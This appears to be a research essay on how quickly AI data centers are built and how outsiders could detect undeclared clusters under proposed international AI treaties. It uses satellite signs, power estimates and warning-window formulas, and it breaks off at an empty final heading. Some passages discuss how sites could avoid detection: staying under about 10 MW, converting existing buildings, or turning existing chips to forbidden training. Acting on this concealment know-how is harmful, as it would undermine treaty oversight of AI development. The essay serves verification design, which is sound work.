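Many American projects are running late. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that SynMax, a data company, used satellite analysis to find that about 40 percent of the sites due in 2026 would probably be more than three months late. The companies deny it. *America's Data Center Build-Out Is Falling Way Behind Schedule* (Blunt, 2026) reported in June that the gap between plans and construction had widened in recent months, and attributed this to equipment backlogs, permit fights and a lack of power. A Bloomberg article in April cited Sightline Climate, a research firm, which found that only about 5 GW of the roughly 12 GW expected in 2026 was under construction. Other outlets turned this into a claim that half of all projects faced delay or cancellation.

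SemiAnalysis replied in June with *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). It says the two largest cloud companies alone have more than 5 GW of their own sites under construction, not counting leased ones. It argues that most of the supposedly delayed capacity consists of announcements that never had land, power or equipment orders. For example, Energy Abundance promised 300 MW of a 5 GW "Data City" in 2026, but satellite images show no work at the site. Over six months, SemiAnalysis's own forecast for the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 percent for sites that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5 percent for leased ones.

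SemiAnalysis sells that forecast, but its argument is compatible with most of the evidence for delays. The forecast already assumes that many announced dates are too early, so it can stay the same when companies miss them. Knuhtsen and colleagues also document serious delays. DataOne, a developer with no American track record, planned to deliver the first 50 MW of a New Jersey site for Nebius in four months from March 2025. Late deliveries pushed that to six months, and then installing the cooling and electrical equipment took longer than building the shell. On December 15 workers were still installing the second half of the chillers, and Nebius had about 25 MW running instead of the 100 MW promised for the end of the year. The first 50 MW took 10 or 11 months.

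That is almost three times the promised duration, but still far faster than an ordinary build. Promises of a few months deserve suspicion, though a project that misses one can still be fast.

#### How much capacity is running

Ed Zitron, a technology writer and critic of the AI industry, doubts that the capacity exists. He wrote in his newsletter Where's Your Ed At in May 2026 that nobody had yet built a 1 GW data center. Citing sources who knew the Abilene site, he reported that only two buildings were running there and that a third was finished but had hardly any equipment inside. Microsoft said it had added about 2 GW in six months, but Zitron could find only about 342 MW at its two best-known sites, Fairwater Wisconsin and Fairwater Atlanta. Microsoft promised him an answer but did not send one.

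Zitron was right about Abilene, where Epoch AI had counted twice as many buildings a few weeks earlier. Four months later, Oracle reported six buildings delivered. His figure for the two Fairwater sites is probably too low. Epoch AI estimated twice as much that May, 690 MW of IT power. Zitron worked from permit applications, and in Atlanta he added up the capacity of the backup generators, which Epoch AI warns can be far below a large AI site's peak power. The Information's report of more than 350 MW running in Wisconsin also fits Epoch AI's estimate better than Zitron's 117 MW.

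Zitron's claim that nobody had built a gigawatt campus has not held up. Epoch AI puts New Carlisle above 1 GW of facility power from March 2026, and by late November it listed two campuses with more than 1 GW of IT power alone. Microsoft's company-wide total remains unexplained. The total may include leased and unannounced sites, but Zitron found that several projects Microsoft had announced since 2024 had barely progressed. Work stopped for ten months at one of Microsoft's three sites in Catawba County, North Carolina.

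Zitron also complains that companies and reporters call a campus operational when only one phase of it has started. Amazon called New Carlisle "fully operational" when seven of its 30 planned buildings were running. This misleads investors about how much of the campus is earning money. The label matters less for a facility-based rule, because those seven buildings held about 300,000 H100-equivalents, three times a limit of 100,000.

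#### Local opposition

Opposition from residents has slowed some projects and led to the cancellation of others. By April 2026, at least 12 states had bills to freeze data center construction, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, and four Indiana counties had imposed freezes. Lordstown has banned future data centers. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that these measures mostly cover places where nobody was about to build, and Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide ban, had less than 5 MW planned. Projects with land, money and equipment orders are rarely cancelled, although opposition can add months of hearings, as in New Mexico. Developers who expect to lose a vote often withdraw and move to a friendlier county. Moving saves the project but restarts much of the lead time, unless the developer already holds land elsewhere, as the largest companies do.

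### Whether larger clusters take longer

In an essay written when Colossus 1 was still the largest cluster, Epoch AI argued that every tenfold increase in computing capacity adds about a year to lead times. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands in about six months. A data center costing $3 billion takes one to two years, and one costing $10 billion or more takes two to three years if it also needs a power plant. At $300 billion, the limit is the supply of chips, and a new chip factory takes four to five years to build. Investors also prefer to see the returns on one step before paying for the next, so the delays accumulate. On this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, instead of around 2030 as the trend implies.

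The essay allows that the effect might be only four months per tenfold increase, and that money or automation could shorten it. Its lead time runs from planning a model to releasing it, so the site dates can test only the construction part.

Among the six running sites in the table of build times, the size of the first phase had almost no rank correlation with the time to first operation. The largest, 398 MW of IT power at New Carlisle, took 16 months, and the smallest, 76 MW at Prometheus, took 41. Zitron mentions a 1 MW data center in North Carolina that took 11 months from groundbreaking to opening, three months longer than the first 239 MW at Colossus 2. Six large sites are too few to rule out a modest effect of size, but urgency, access to power and having an existing building clearly mattered more.

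Larger data centers do take longer to reach full size. By Epoch AI's dates, xAI needed about four months to reach 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 and almost 16 months to reach 1.1 million at Colossus 2, which is 11 months longer for 11 times the capacity. Abilene went from 127,000 to just over a million H100-equivalents in 13 months, or about 14 months per tenfold increase. New Carlisle has grown more slowly. Epoch AI's figure of one year per tenfold increase is therefore a fair description of how long it takes to fill a campus, but it is of little use for predicting when the first chips start running.

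How much these build times affect a rule depends on where it sets its limit. xAI would have crossed a limit of one million H100-equivalents after 16 months, and Oracle after 29. The first phase alone exceeded a limit of 100,000 at every running site in the table except Prometheus, which began with 87,000. Newer chips also put more computing into each building. Epoch AI expects the first building at Shackelford to hold 308,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times as many as Abilene's first building, with 36 percent more IT power.

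## What outsiders can see during construction, and when

Most of these build dates come from satellite images, but the analysts usually knew where to look. Epoch AI first learns of a site from company announcements, news reports, social media posts or other people's databases, and then finds it in the images. An inspector has no such lead when searching for an *undeclared facility*, a data center that a party to an agreement should have reported but did not. The inspector needs construction to be visible early and recognizable as a data center.

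### The order in which signs appear

Ordinary satellite cameras record reflected sunlight, so they show only the outside of a building, and clouds block the view. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images about every three days, with each pixel covering a 10-meter square of ground. These images are detailed enough to show bare earth or a new roof. Janosov's *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* uses them to study how much plant cover construction removes. Companies such as Airbus and Vantor sell much sharper images for hundreds to several thousand dollars each. Google Earth has sharp images for free, but old ones are easier to get than new ones.

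The table follows the order of construction that the Federation of American Scientists uses to track progress. The last column covers a builder who moves into an existing building.

| Sign | Pixel size needed | New site | Converted building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared land | 10 m | Yes | Little or none |
| Foundations and steel frame | Sharper than 10 m | Yes | None |
| Finished roof | 10 m | Yes | Already there |
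| Substation | 50 cm | Usually | New or already there |
| Cooling towers | 50 cm | If the design uses them | If the design uses them |
| Fans on air-cooled chillers | 30 cm or less | If the design uses them | If the design uses them |
| Gas turbines | 50 cm | With on-site power | With on-site power |

The first signs of construction can appear well before any announcement. In Ajman, United Arab Emirates, an image from May 3, 2024 showed two fenced construction yards and storage units more than five months before the builder, Khazna, announced its data center. But nothing in the image pointed to a data center, and a housing development was going up nearby. On October 14, the day before the announcement, a Sentinel-2 image showed the outline of the site and a dark line across it. A sharper image a month later showed that the line was the start of a paved road.

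Later images showed that Khazna had overstated its progress. The company reported on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but less than three weeks earlier crews had not finished the foundations. The Federation of American Scientists judged that the steel was only nearing completion around late August. The roof was well advanced by mid-November, 18 months after the first image of the yards. Images from the foundation stage can also show how many rows of racks the builder plans, which the roof later hides.

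Clearing and foundations look much the same for a warehouse as for a data center. Epoch AI recognizes an AI data center by the combination of cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators beside the building, and a substation nearby. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. The distinctive equipment arrives late. At Abilene, crews started clearing land 16 months before the first building was fully running, but the chillers (cooling units) were in place only about three months before that point. At Colossus 2, Epoch AI counted the 121 chillers six weeks before it judged that the first cluster was operating.

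An analyst who already suspects that a data center is being built in an area can use the earlier signs, such as cleared land. Epoch AI read that Amazon was building data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, and searched the county for freshly cleared land. It found a large patch with buildings that matched Amazon's campus in Indiana. It has also found sites by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft data centers in Ohio that it noticed while looking for Meta's.

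### Estimating power from cooling units

A data center turns almost all its electricity into heat, so the size of its cooling equipment indicates how much power it can use. Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that his team estimates power first, then uses it to estimate computing capacity and cost.

The analysts identify the type of cooling, then count the units and the fans on each one. For cooling towers, they also measure fan width. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products estimates each unit's cooling capacity from these features. The analysts multiply this by the number of units to get the total for the site. Part of this capacity removes heat from lighting and power supplies, so they divide by an overhead factor to get IT power. They then multiply by 1.2 or 1.4 to get facility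 power.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, equivalent to about 212 MW of cooling. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and facility power, so at Google's usual ratio of facility power to IT power, 1.2, the building's IT power would be between 175 and 210 MW.

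According to Epoch AI, a cooling unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch AI's model predicts, because the model has no information on how hard the unit runs. The predictions have so far fallen between 77 and 118 percent of the reference values. But Epoch AI adjusted the model using those same values, so errors at new sites may be larger.

Misidentifying equipment can cause a much bigger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

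For Colossus 1, the Federation of American Scientists reports a range of 200 to 500 MW from this method and compares it with a published capacity of 300 MW, which is the grid supply that xAI requested. Epoch AI now estimates the site's IT power alone at 340 MW, which implies 410 to 480 MW of facility power, near the top of the Federation's range.

The uncertainty grows when an analyst converts power into computing capacity. At a ratio of 1.4, the range for Colossus 1 corresponds to 143 to 357 MW of IT power. The low figure would support about 100,000 H100s, and the high figure would support about 415,000 H100-equivalents if the site used the newer chips found at Colossus 2. An inspector could be fairly confident that such a site exceeded a limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents, but could not tell whether it exceeded 300,000.

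Other evidence can narrow the range. For each building at Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power, from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Substations can also help. Two of the three at Colossus 1 are about the same size, and the utility had given the capacity of one as 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that the other could supply about as much, which matched the utility's plans. But substations carry only grid power, so estimates based on them are too low for sites that also use turbines.

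### Converted buildings

xAI built Colossus 1 in an existing factory, so there was no land clearing, foundation work, steel frame or new roof for outsiders to see. Apart from a new road, the visible signs were equipment that xAI added outside, such as cooling units, turbines and substations, which crews usually install late in a project. Analysts also couldn't use old images of the foundations to work out how many racks would fit, because the floor was designed for making appliances.

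The images would also have had to be taken at the right time. Between May 2024 and April 2025, the sharp Google Earth images that the Federation of American Scientists used for Ajman had gaps of 197 and 138 days between them. xAI's 122-day conversion would have fit within either gap. Sentinel-2 would have passed over about 40 times in that period, but its images are too coarse to identify a chiller the shape of a shipping container.

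A single pass of sharp satellite images over a country the size of Egypt would cost $15 million at the lowest price the Federation of American Scientists quotes, about $15 per square kilometer. For new sites, an analyst can save most of that by looking for cleared land in the free images and buying sharp ones only for those places. That search would miss a converted factory. Governments with their own imaging satellites don't pay these prices, but their analysts still need a reason to look at one old factory rather than another.

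### Sites with their own power plants

Electricity records offer another way to find a data center. A data center's power use is high and nearly constant, while most commercial buildings use much more power at some times of day than at others. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a utility could notice a steady load of 10 MW, but that smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines produce similar loads. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some using as much as 500 MW. The records would give inspectors a list of places to check, if the utility was willing to share them.

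When a data center generates power on site, some or all of its load is missing from utility records. In September 2024 the grid could have powered at most a third of the chips at Colossus, so an analyst relying on the utility's figures would have missed most of the cluster.

The power plant is easy to spot. From above, gas turbines look like rows of identical machines with round exhaust stacks and square air filters. Backup diesel generators are smaller boxes, usually lined up along the data hall. A site far from a gas main also needs a new pipeline, and laying it disturbs the ground along the whole route.

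People living near Colossus noticed the turbines before anyone published an aerial image of them. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, residents reported turbines in the summer of 2024. On August 1 the law center, a nonprofit that represents opponents of the project, asked the county for any permits and learned there were none. Nobody outside the company had a full count until a photographer flew over the site on March 31, 2025.

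The photographs showed 35 turbines, more than twice the 15 in xAI's permit application. Memphis's mayor responded that only 15 were running. The law center commissioned a second flight with a thermal camera, and the images it released on April 24 showed more than 30 running. xAI had applied for the permit only in January 2025, and the county approved it on July 2. The Federation of American Scientists and DatacenterDynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center* both incorrectly describe 15 of the turbines as already permitted at the time of the flights.

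The cluster had been running for more than seven months by the first flight, and Epoch AI estimates that it had had 200,000 chips since February. The photographs were strong evidence in a pollution dispute, but they would have come far too late to warn anyone about a new AI cluster. They did affect xAI's actions, since the company removed the unpermitted turbines after the law center threatened to sue in June. A satellite image from October 19 showed only 12 turbines.

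The turbines for Colossus 2 also became widely known only after the chips were running. xAI began installing them in Southaven, Mississippi, on August 1, 2025, according to Earthjustice's *60 Day Notice of Intent to Sue xAI Southaven Mississippi*. A satellite had photographed them by September 8, but Epoch AI did not publish its database of sites until November. Epoch AI dates the first cluster's operation to October 19. The Southern Environmental Law Center describes noise complaints in November as the first public indication that the turbines were operating.

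Fences and trees hide the Southaven plant from most of its neighbors. To see over them, Evan Simon, a reporter for the news outlet Floodlight, flew a thermal drone from the backyard of a resident across the street. The flight took months to prepare, and a winter storm delayed it further, Gillies recounts in *Inside the reporting*. The images showed at least 15 turbines running, and emails that Simon obtained from regulators gave a more complete count, confirming that 27 were on site. By July 2026, similar emails put xAI's total at 59, mostly in Southaven, according to The Next Web's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*.

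Heat can also reveal running chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes infrared imaging as particularly promising for finding concealed data centers, because computing equipment gives off a lot of heat. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, takes thermal images with 3.5-meter pixels, which should be sharp enough to pick out a single building. Steam from cooling towers is another sign, which Epoch AI used to confirm that two buildings at Google's data center in Lancaster were operating. But heat and steam appear only when the equipment is on, so these methods are better for detecting a violation in progress than for warning of one.

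### How small a site can be and still stand out

Smaller sites show weaker signs. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the cooling needed at sites of different sizes with the cooling on ordinary buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
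| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Small packaged units | 43% of American commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because it fits into about 2,000 square meters but needs a kind of cooling tower that only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a shipping container and has nothing distinctive on the outside. There are also more data centers that a smaller site could be mistaken for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

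Satellites can reportedly detect sites above about 10 MW reliably, but detection gets much harder below that. The evidence for the 10 MW figure is a small test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who built a program to distinguish data centers from other buildings. The program recognized every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below it. Those four used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, so the real cutoff could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW. The test also measured only whether the program could recognize a data center when pointed at one, which is easier than searching a whole country.

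Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The figure also does not apply to every design. Amazon's standard data centers can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips without any obvious cooling equipment outside, though Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

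A limit of 10 MW will also correspond to more computing over time. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, 10 MW, which supports 10,000 H100s, would support about 100,000 H100-equivalents with chips five years newer. A rule that relied on satellites to find undeclared sites would then miss much larger clusters than it would today.

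All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten think it might be able to conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the larger figure difficult to hide. They base this on judgment rather than tests, and they list concealment among the questions that need more research. A state can keep aircraft out of its airspace, but satellites can photograph a site without permission. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining images with inspections of suspect sites, since inspectors can look inside a building that seems ordinary from above.

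A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks compares this problem to one that negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty faced. Sensors couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and the governments couldn't agree on inspections, so the treaty left out underground tests. An agreement on AI might similarly have to leave out clusters too small to find.

### The dispute over secrecy

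Epoch AI argues that gigawatt data centers are very hard to keep secret because their cooling equipment is visible from space and building one takes thousands of workers from several organizations, who are hard to vet. It therefore rejects the common comparison with the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the first atomic bomb.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing power behind AI, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that images can't show chips, but argues they can confirm construction and support rough estimates of capacity.

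Epoch AI has since answered part of the objection, because its estimates of IT power are usually accurate enough to tell a 300 MW site from a 100 MW one. The objection about chips still stands. Epoch AI usually infers chip types from records of which companies own which chips, and it often can't tell who is using the chips. For an undeclared facility, those records might be missing or false.

None of this contradicts the claim that gigawatt sites are hard to hide, since someone can know that a data center exists without knowing what is in it. The gaps in Epoch AI's coverage are better evidence against that claim. Epoch AI estimates that the sites in its database held 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. In November 2025 the estimate was 15 percent. The rest isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI gives priority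 to the largest sites, and many smaller ones add up to a lot of capacity.

The American sites are also weak evidence of whether outsiders would notice a secret project, because their builders mostly announced them. Epoch AI has estimated the size of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, which suggests that outsiders can assess a large data center in a less open country if they know where it is. But the large on-site power plant in Utah started up almost unnoticed, and a builder who can finish in four months needs to keep a site secret for only months rather than years.

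## How much warning a rule on facilities would get

Outsiders often recognize a new data center late in its construction, and sometimes only after its chips are running. Whether that is too late depends on how long the forbidden work takes once the chips run and how long other governments need to stop it. Published proposals for AI treaties contain many deadlines, but few address this problem.

### What the proposals require

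The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Training runs that use more than 10²² arithmetic operations in total would need approval, and those above 10²⁴ would be illegal. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used about three times the 10²⁴ limit.

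Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days from the start of the treaty to declare their clusters. After that they would update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to locate large data centers "in days or weeks". Under their schedule, monitoring would cover clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years.

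This schedule covers chips that already exist when the treaty starts. The draft gives no figure for how much warning others would get before a new secret site starts running. The 120 days are also almost exactly how long xAI reported taking to convert its Memphis factory. A government that began such a conversion on the day the treaty took effect could have 100,000 chips running within days of the first declarations.

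*Verifying International Agreements on AI* takes a narrower approach, in which owners would declare their large clusters and what they use them for. A verifier would check the declarations "periodically, at a chosen frequency", which the parties would have to agree on. The rules would cover only "large-scale" computing, meaning an amount that thousands of chips can do over several months. A bigger cluster can do the same work much faster, which could leave too little time to catch it. Work that takes 5,000 chips three months would take 100,000 chips less than five days.

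Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison includes two other proposals. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, sets no size limit and concentrates on methods such as satellite images, power records, whistleblowers and inspections. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations, require a license for those above 10²⁵, and ban computing speeds above 10¹⁹ operations a second, about 10,000 H100s. The comparison lists what each proposal would watch, but not how soon each would find a new site.

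An operator who respects a limit on cluster size can't quickly break a limit on training. At the maximum speed in *A Narrow Path*, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take more than three years. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit in the draft treaty. If someone secretly builds a much larger cluster, that protection disappears, and the warning depends on how long the building takes and how soon others notice.

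### A formula for the warning window

The warning window, W, can be written as

W = C − s − d + T

C is the build time. The delay s runs from the start of work to the first sign outsiders can see, and d is the further time they need to reach a firm judgment. T is the time the finished cluster takes to complete the forbidden training. Outsiders can intervene only if W, the time between their judgment and the end of training, is longer than R, their response time. If W is negative, they reach their judgment after the training is over.

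The formula assumes that all the cluster's chips start at once. It allows s to be negative because a permit application or an equipment order can reveal a site before the groundwork begins.

For example, suppose someone uses a secret cluster of 100,000 H100s to break a ban on training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training achieves 40 percent of that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, the cluster does 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reaches the limit in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, so T is about one month.

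This section assumes for now that s and d together take three months. The average build times from Carnegie described earlier are 25 months for sites on the grid and 13 months for sites with their own power. xAI's first conversion took about four months. The table shows the window for each build time, and how the window changes when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | 25-month build | 13-month build | 4-month build |
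|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 23 | 11 | 2 |
| Firm judgment after 1 month | 25 | 13 | 4 |
| Firm judgment after 6 months | 20 | 8 | −1 |
| Cluster of 300,000 chips | 22 | 10 | 1 |
| Limit of 10²⁴ operations | 22 | 10 | 1 |
| Limit of 10²⁷ operations | 31.5 | 19.5 | 10.5 |

A one-month change in any term changes the window by a month, so the terms that vary most matter most. Build time varies by 21 months across the three cases, far more than anything else in the table except the training limit. The speed of detection hardly matters for a slow build, but it determines whether there is any warning of a four-month build.

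Raising the training limit to 10²⁷ operations adds more than eight months to every window, but only because it permits runs ten times larger. A stricter limit shortens the windows. At 10²⁴ operations, the forbidden training takes seven hours, so practically all the warning has to come before training starts. Scher and colleagues get just under three hours because they assume 50 percent utilization and lower-precision arithmetic, which is twice as fast. Under their assumptions, the run of 10²⁶ operations would take 12 days instead of 29.

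What people noticed in Memphis provides a check on the fast case. Suppose a rule had forbidden the 100,000 chips of Colossus, and they all started on September 2, 2024, as Musk said. A run of 10²⁶ operations would have ended around October 1. The local chamber of commerce announced the project on June 5, 118 days before that. On August 1, environmental lawyers alerted by residents asked the county about turbine permits. An inspector who realized that day that the site was breaking the rule would have had 61 days before the run ended.

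A builder that wanted secrecy would not have made the June announcement, so the August date is the better guide, and it gives two months of warning, the same as the table. The actual warning may be shorter, because the lawyers were asking about air pollution and did not need to work out how many chips the turbines were powering. Epoch AI also estimates that the first 25,000 chips were running by about August 11. If xAI had begun training on those, the run would have ended five or six days sooner.

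### Turning existing chips to a forbidden use

A government or company that already has a large cluster doesn't need to build one, so C drops out of the formula. s becomes the delay before the first sign of misuse, and the window is T − s − d. With three months for s and d, a 100,000-chip cluster would finish its forbidden run two months before anyone reached a firm judgment.

At the same 40 percent use, a million H100-equivalents would perform 10²⁶ operations in three days, and Colossus 2, with about 1.5 million, would take two. Several companies now own sites of this size. Satellite images would show no change if one of these sites began training a forbidden model, because its buildings would draw roughly the same power as when serving customers.

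Detection can be much faster inside a declared facility, because inspectors have access. Scher and colleagues want continuous checks by on-site inspectors, cameras and power meters, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify. But a cluster of 100,000 chips could still pass their 10²⁴ limit in one night, so monitoring would have to detect a violation within hours.

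A more promising method is to make the forbidden use slow. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. Scher and Thiergart describe splitting a cluster into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The chips could still answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently train a large model together. This lengthens T in the formula without anyone having to detect a violation. Scher and Thiergart think the method needs only minor changes to existing technology, although inspectors would need access to the building to check that nobody had added faster cables.

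Small errors in the accounting matter at the largest sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that external sensors attached to the chips can only estimate how much work they do, so this method suits rules that can tolerate a small undeclared share. At a site with a million H100-equivalents, an undeclared 10 percent is equivalent to 100,000 H100s, which could finish the run of 10²⁶ operations in a month.

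Destroying the chips would give the longest warning. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the chips and the factories that make them. They decide against it because existing AI services are valuable and they believe inspectors can monitor the chips. Their draft treaty allows limits on chip production, so that no country can stockpile chips and then leave. A country that left would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its clusters during that time.

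A country with large unmonitored clusters could misuse them sooner than it could build new ones, even at the fastest construction speeds. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes the general point that a violator will choose whichever route is least likely to be detected. A rule that covers only new construction would therefore give little warning about the countries that already have the most chips. It would be more useful for countries with few chips, since they would need to acquire more and house them somewhere.

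### When better algorithms make smaller sites sufficient

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a rule on facilities would get less warning over time even if construction doesn't speed up. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year.

Training a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would occupy 100,000 chips for 29 days. After one year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in ten days, or 33,000 chips could do it in 29 days. After a little over two years, about 10,000 chips could do it in 29 days.

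The tests described earlier suggest that satellites begin to miss data centers at roughly that size. With the 1.6-fold yearly gain in computing per watt also included, a site that needs 130 MW today would need less than 10 MW in about 20 months. The builder would also need fewer chips, less cooling and less power equipment, and could rent space in an ordinary data center. In the formula, C falls and both s and d rise.

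Lowering the limit each year would keep the same level of ability illegal, but it would bring many more sites under the rule. A limit that started at 100,000 H100-equivalents would fall to about 1,200 after four years, the size of a cluster at a university or mid-sized company. Scher and colleagues see this as the main reason to restrict research on algorithms as well as hardware, a step they call "normally a bad idea".

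Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven on its own, according to the same estimate. An improvement of that size would shorten the run in the example from 29 days to four. If its discoverers kept it secret, other governments would overestimate their warning time and have no way of knowing.

All of this assumes that training is the dangerous step. A rule might also have to cover the use of finished models, for example to do AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. That judgment is weaker now that AI does a growing share of the leading companies' research. For a model that already exists, T is zero, and the only warning is the time needed to build or take over enough chips to run it.

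### How long a response takes

The window has to be compared with R, but the proposals include little about R. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at the point of detection, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* does not cover enforcement. Scher and colleagues propose the tightest timetable, which would give an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the coalition's council then called for an inspection, the government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

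The draft's weak point is that the council would decide by consensus. Its first two members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft is modeled, an inspection requested by one member instead goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours.

Older treaties offer some evidence of how long each step takes.

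| Step | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, clarification | Up to 10 days | Complaint to reply |
| Chemical weapons, challenge inspection | Up to 8.5 days | 12 hours' notice, up to 108 hours to get inside, up to 84 hours of inspection |
| Chemical weapons, final report | Up to 30 days more | End of inspection to report |
| 2015 Iran deal, disputed site | Up to 24 days | Request for access to entry |
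| 2015 Iran deal, return of UN sanctions | 30 days | Formal complaint to sanctions |
| Iran's Natanz enrichment plant | 52 months | Public disclosure in August 2002 to the first UN sanctions in December 2006 |

Inspections mostly count toward d, because governments use them to reach a firm judgment. A challenge inspection and its report could together take five and a half weeks. If the first sign appeared five weeks into the work, as the public announcement did in Memphis, s and d would add up to about two and a half months, close to the three months assumed above. But no member of the convention requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years, so nobody knows whether a government would keep to that timetable.

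The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It aims to detect a diversion within roughly the time a country would need to turn the material into parts for a bomb. Its goal is one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for spent reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing.

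By the same logic, a finished AI cluster corresponds to plutonium and a half-built one to low-enriched uranium. Under a limit of 10²⁶ operations, inspectors would have to check a cluster of 100,000 chips at least once a month, and one of a million chips every three days. The draft treaty's 90-day updates would be far too slow without the continuous monitoring that goes with them. The IAEA's goals also cover only detection, and governments still need time to act on what inspectors find.

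In negotiating the 2015 nuclear deal, American officials wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough material for one weapon if it broke the agreement, up from the two or three months they estimated before the deal. Inspectors visited the declared enrichment plants often enough to notice a violation there within days or weeks, so most of that year was meant for the response. One year is therefore the best available official estimate of how long a coalition needs to agree on a response and carry it out.

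The time needed also depends on the type of response. The table compares the worked example's windows of 23, 11 and 2 months with four values of R.

| Response | R | 25-month build | 13-month build | 4-month build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting power at a site the inspectors can enter | Days | In time | In time | In time |
| Reimposing agreed sanctions | 1 month | In time | In time | Barely in time |
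| Coalition pressure, as planned for Iran | 1 year | In time | About a month short | Too late |
| New sanctions, as after Natanz | 4 years | Too late | Too late | Too late |

Sanctions don't shut down a cluster, so the second row means only that the penalty would begin before the training ended. The first row requires the host government to cooperate, or at least not to stop inspectors from reaching the switches. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a verifier with doubts could demand a temporary pause while it investigates. Training would stop during the pause, so the violator would gain nothing even if the argument lasted months. This would work well for declared sites but poorly for a converted factory whose owner denies that it contains any chips.

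Domestic rules also take time to enforce. In the NAACP's suit over xAI's turbines, the court took more than six months just to decide that the case could go ahead. An AI regulator with the power to order an immediate shutdown would be faster, but a company could still ask a court to suspend the order.

Short windows also make force more likely. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues permits sabotage, seizure and military strikes as a last resort, normally after sanctions and diplomacy have failed, but waives that order in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". A secret cluster that takes four months to build would nearly always qualify for this exception. Governments facing one would also be tempted to shorten d and act on weaker evidence.

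### Whether deterrence would be enough

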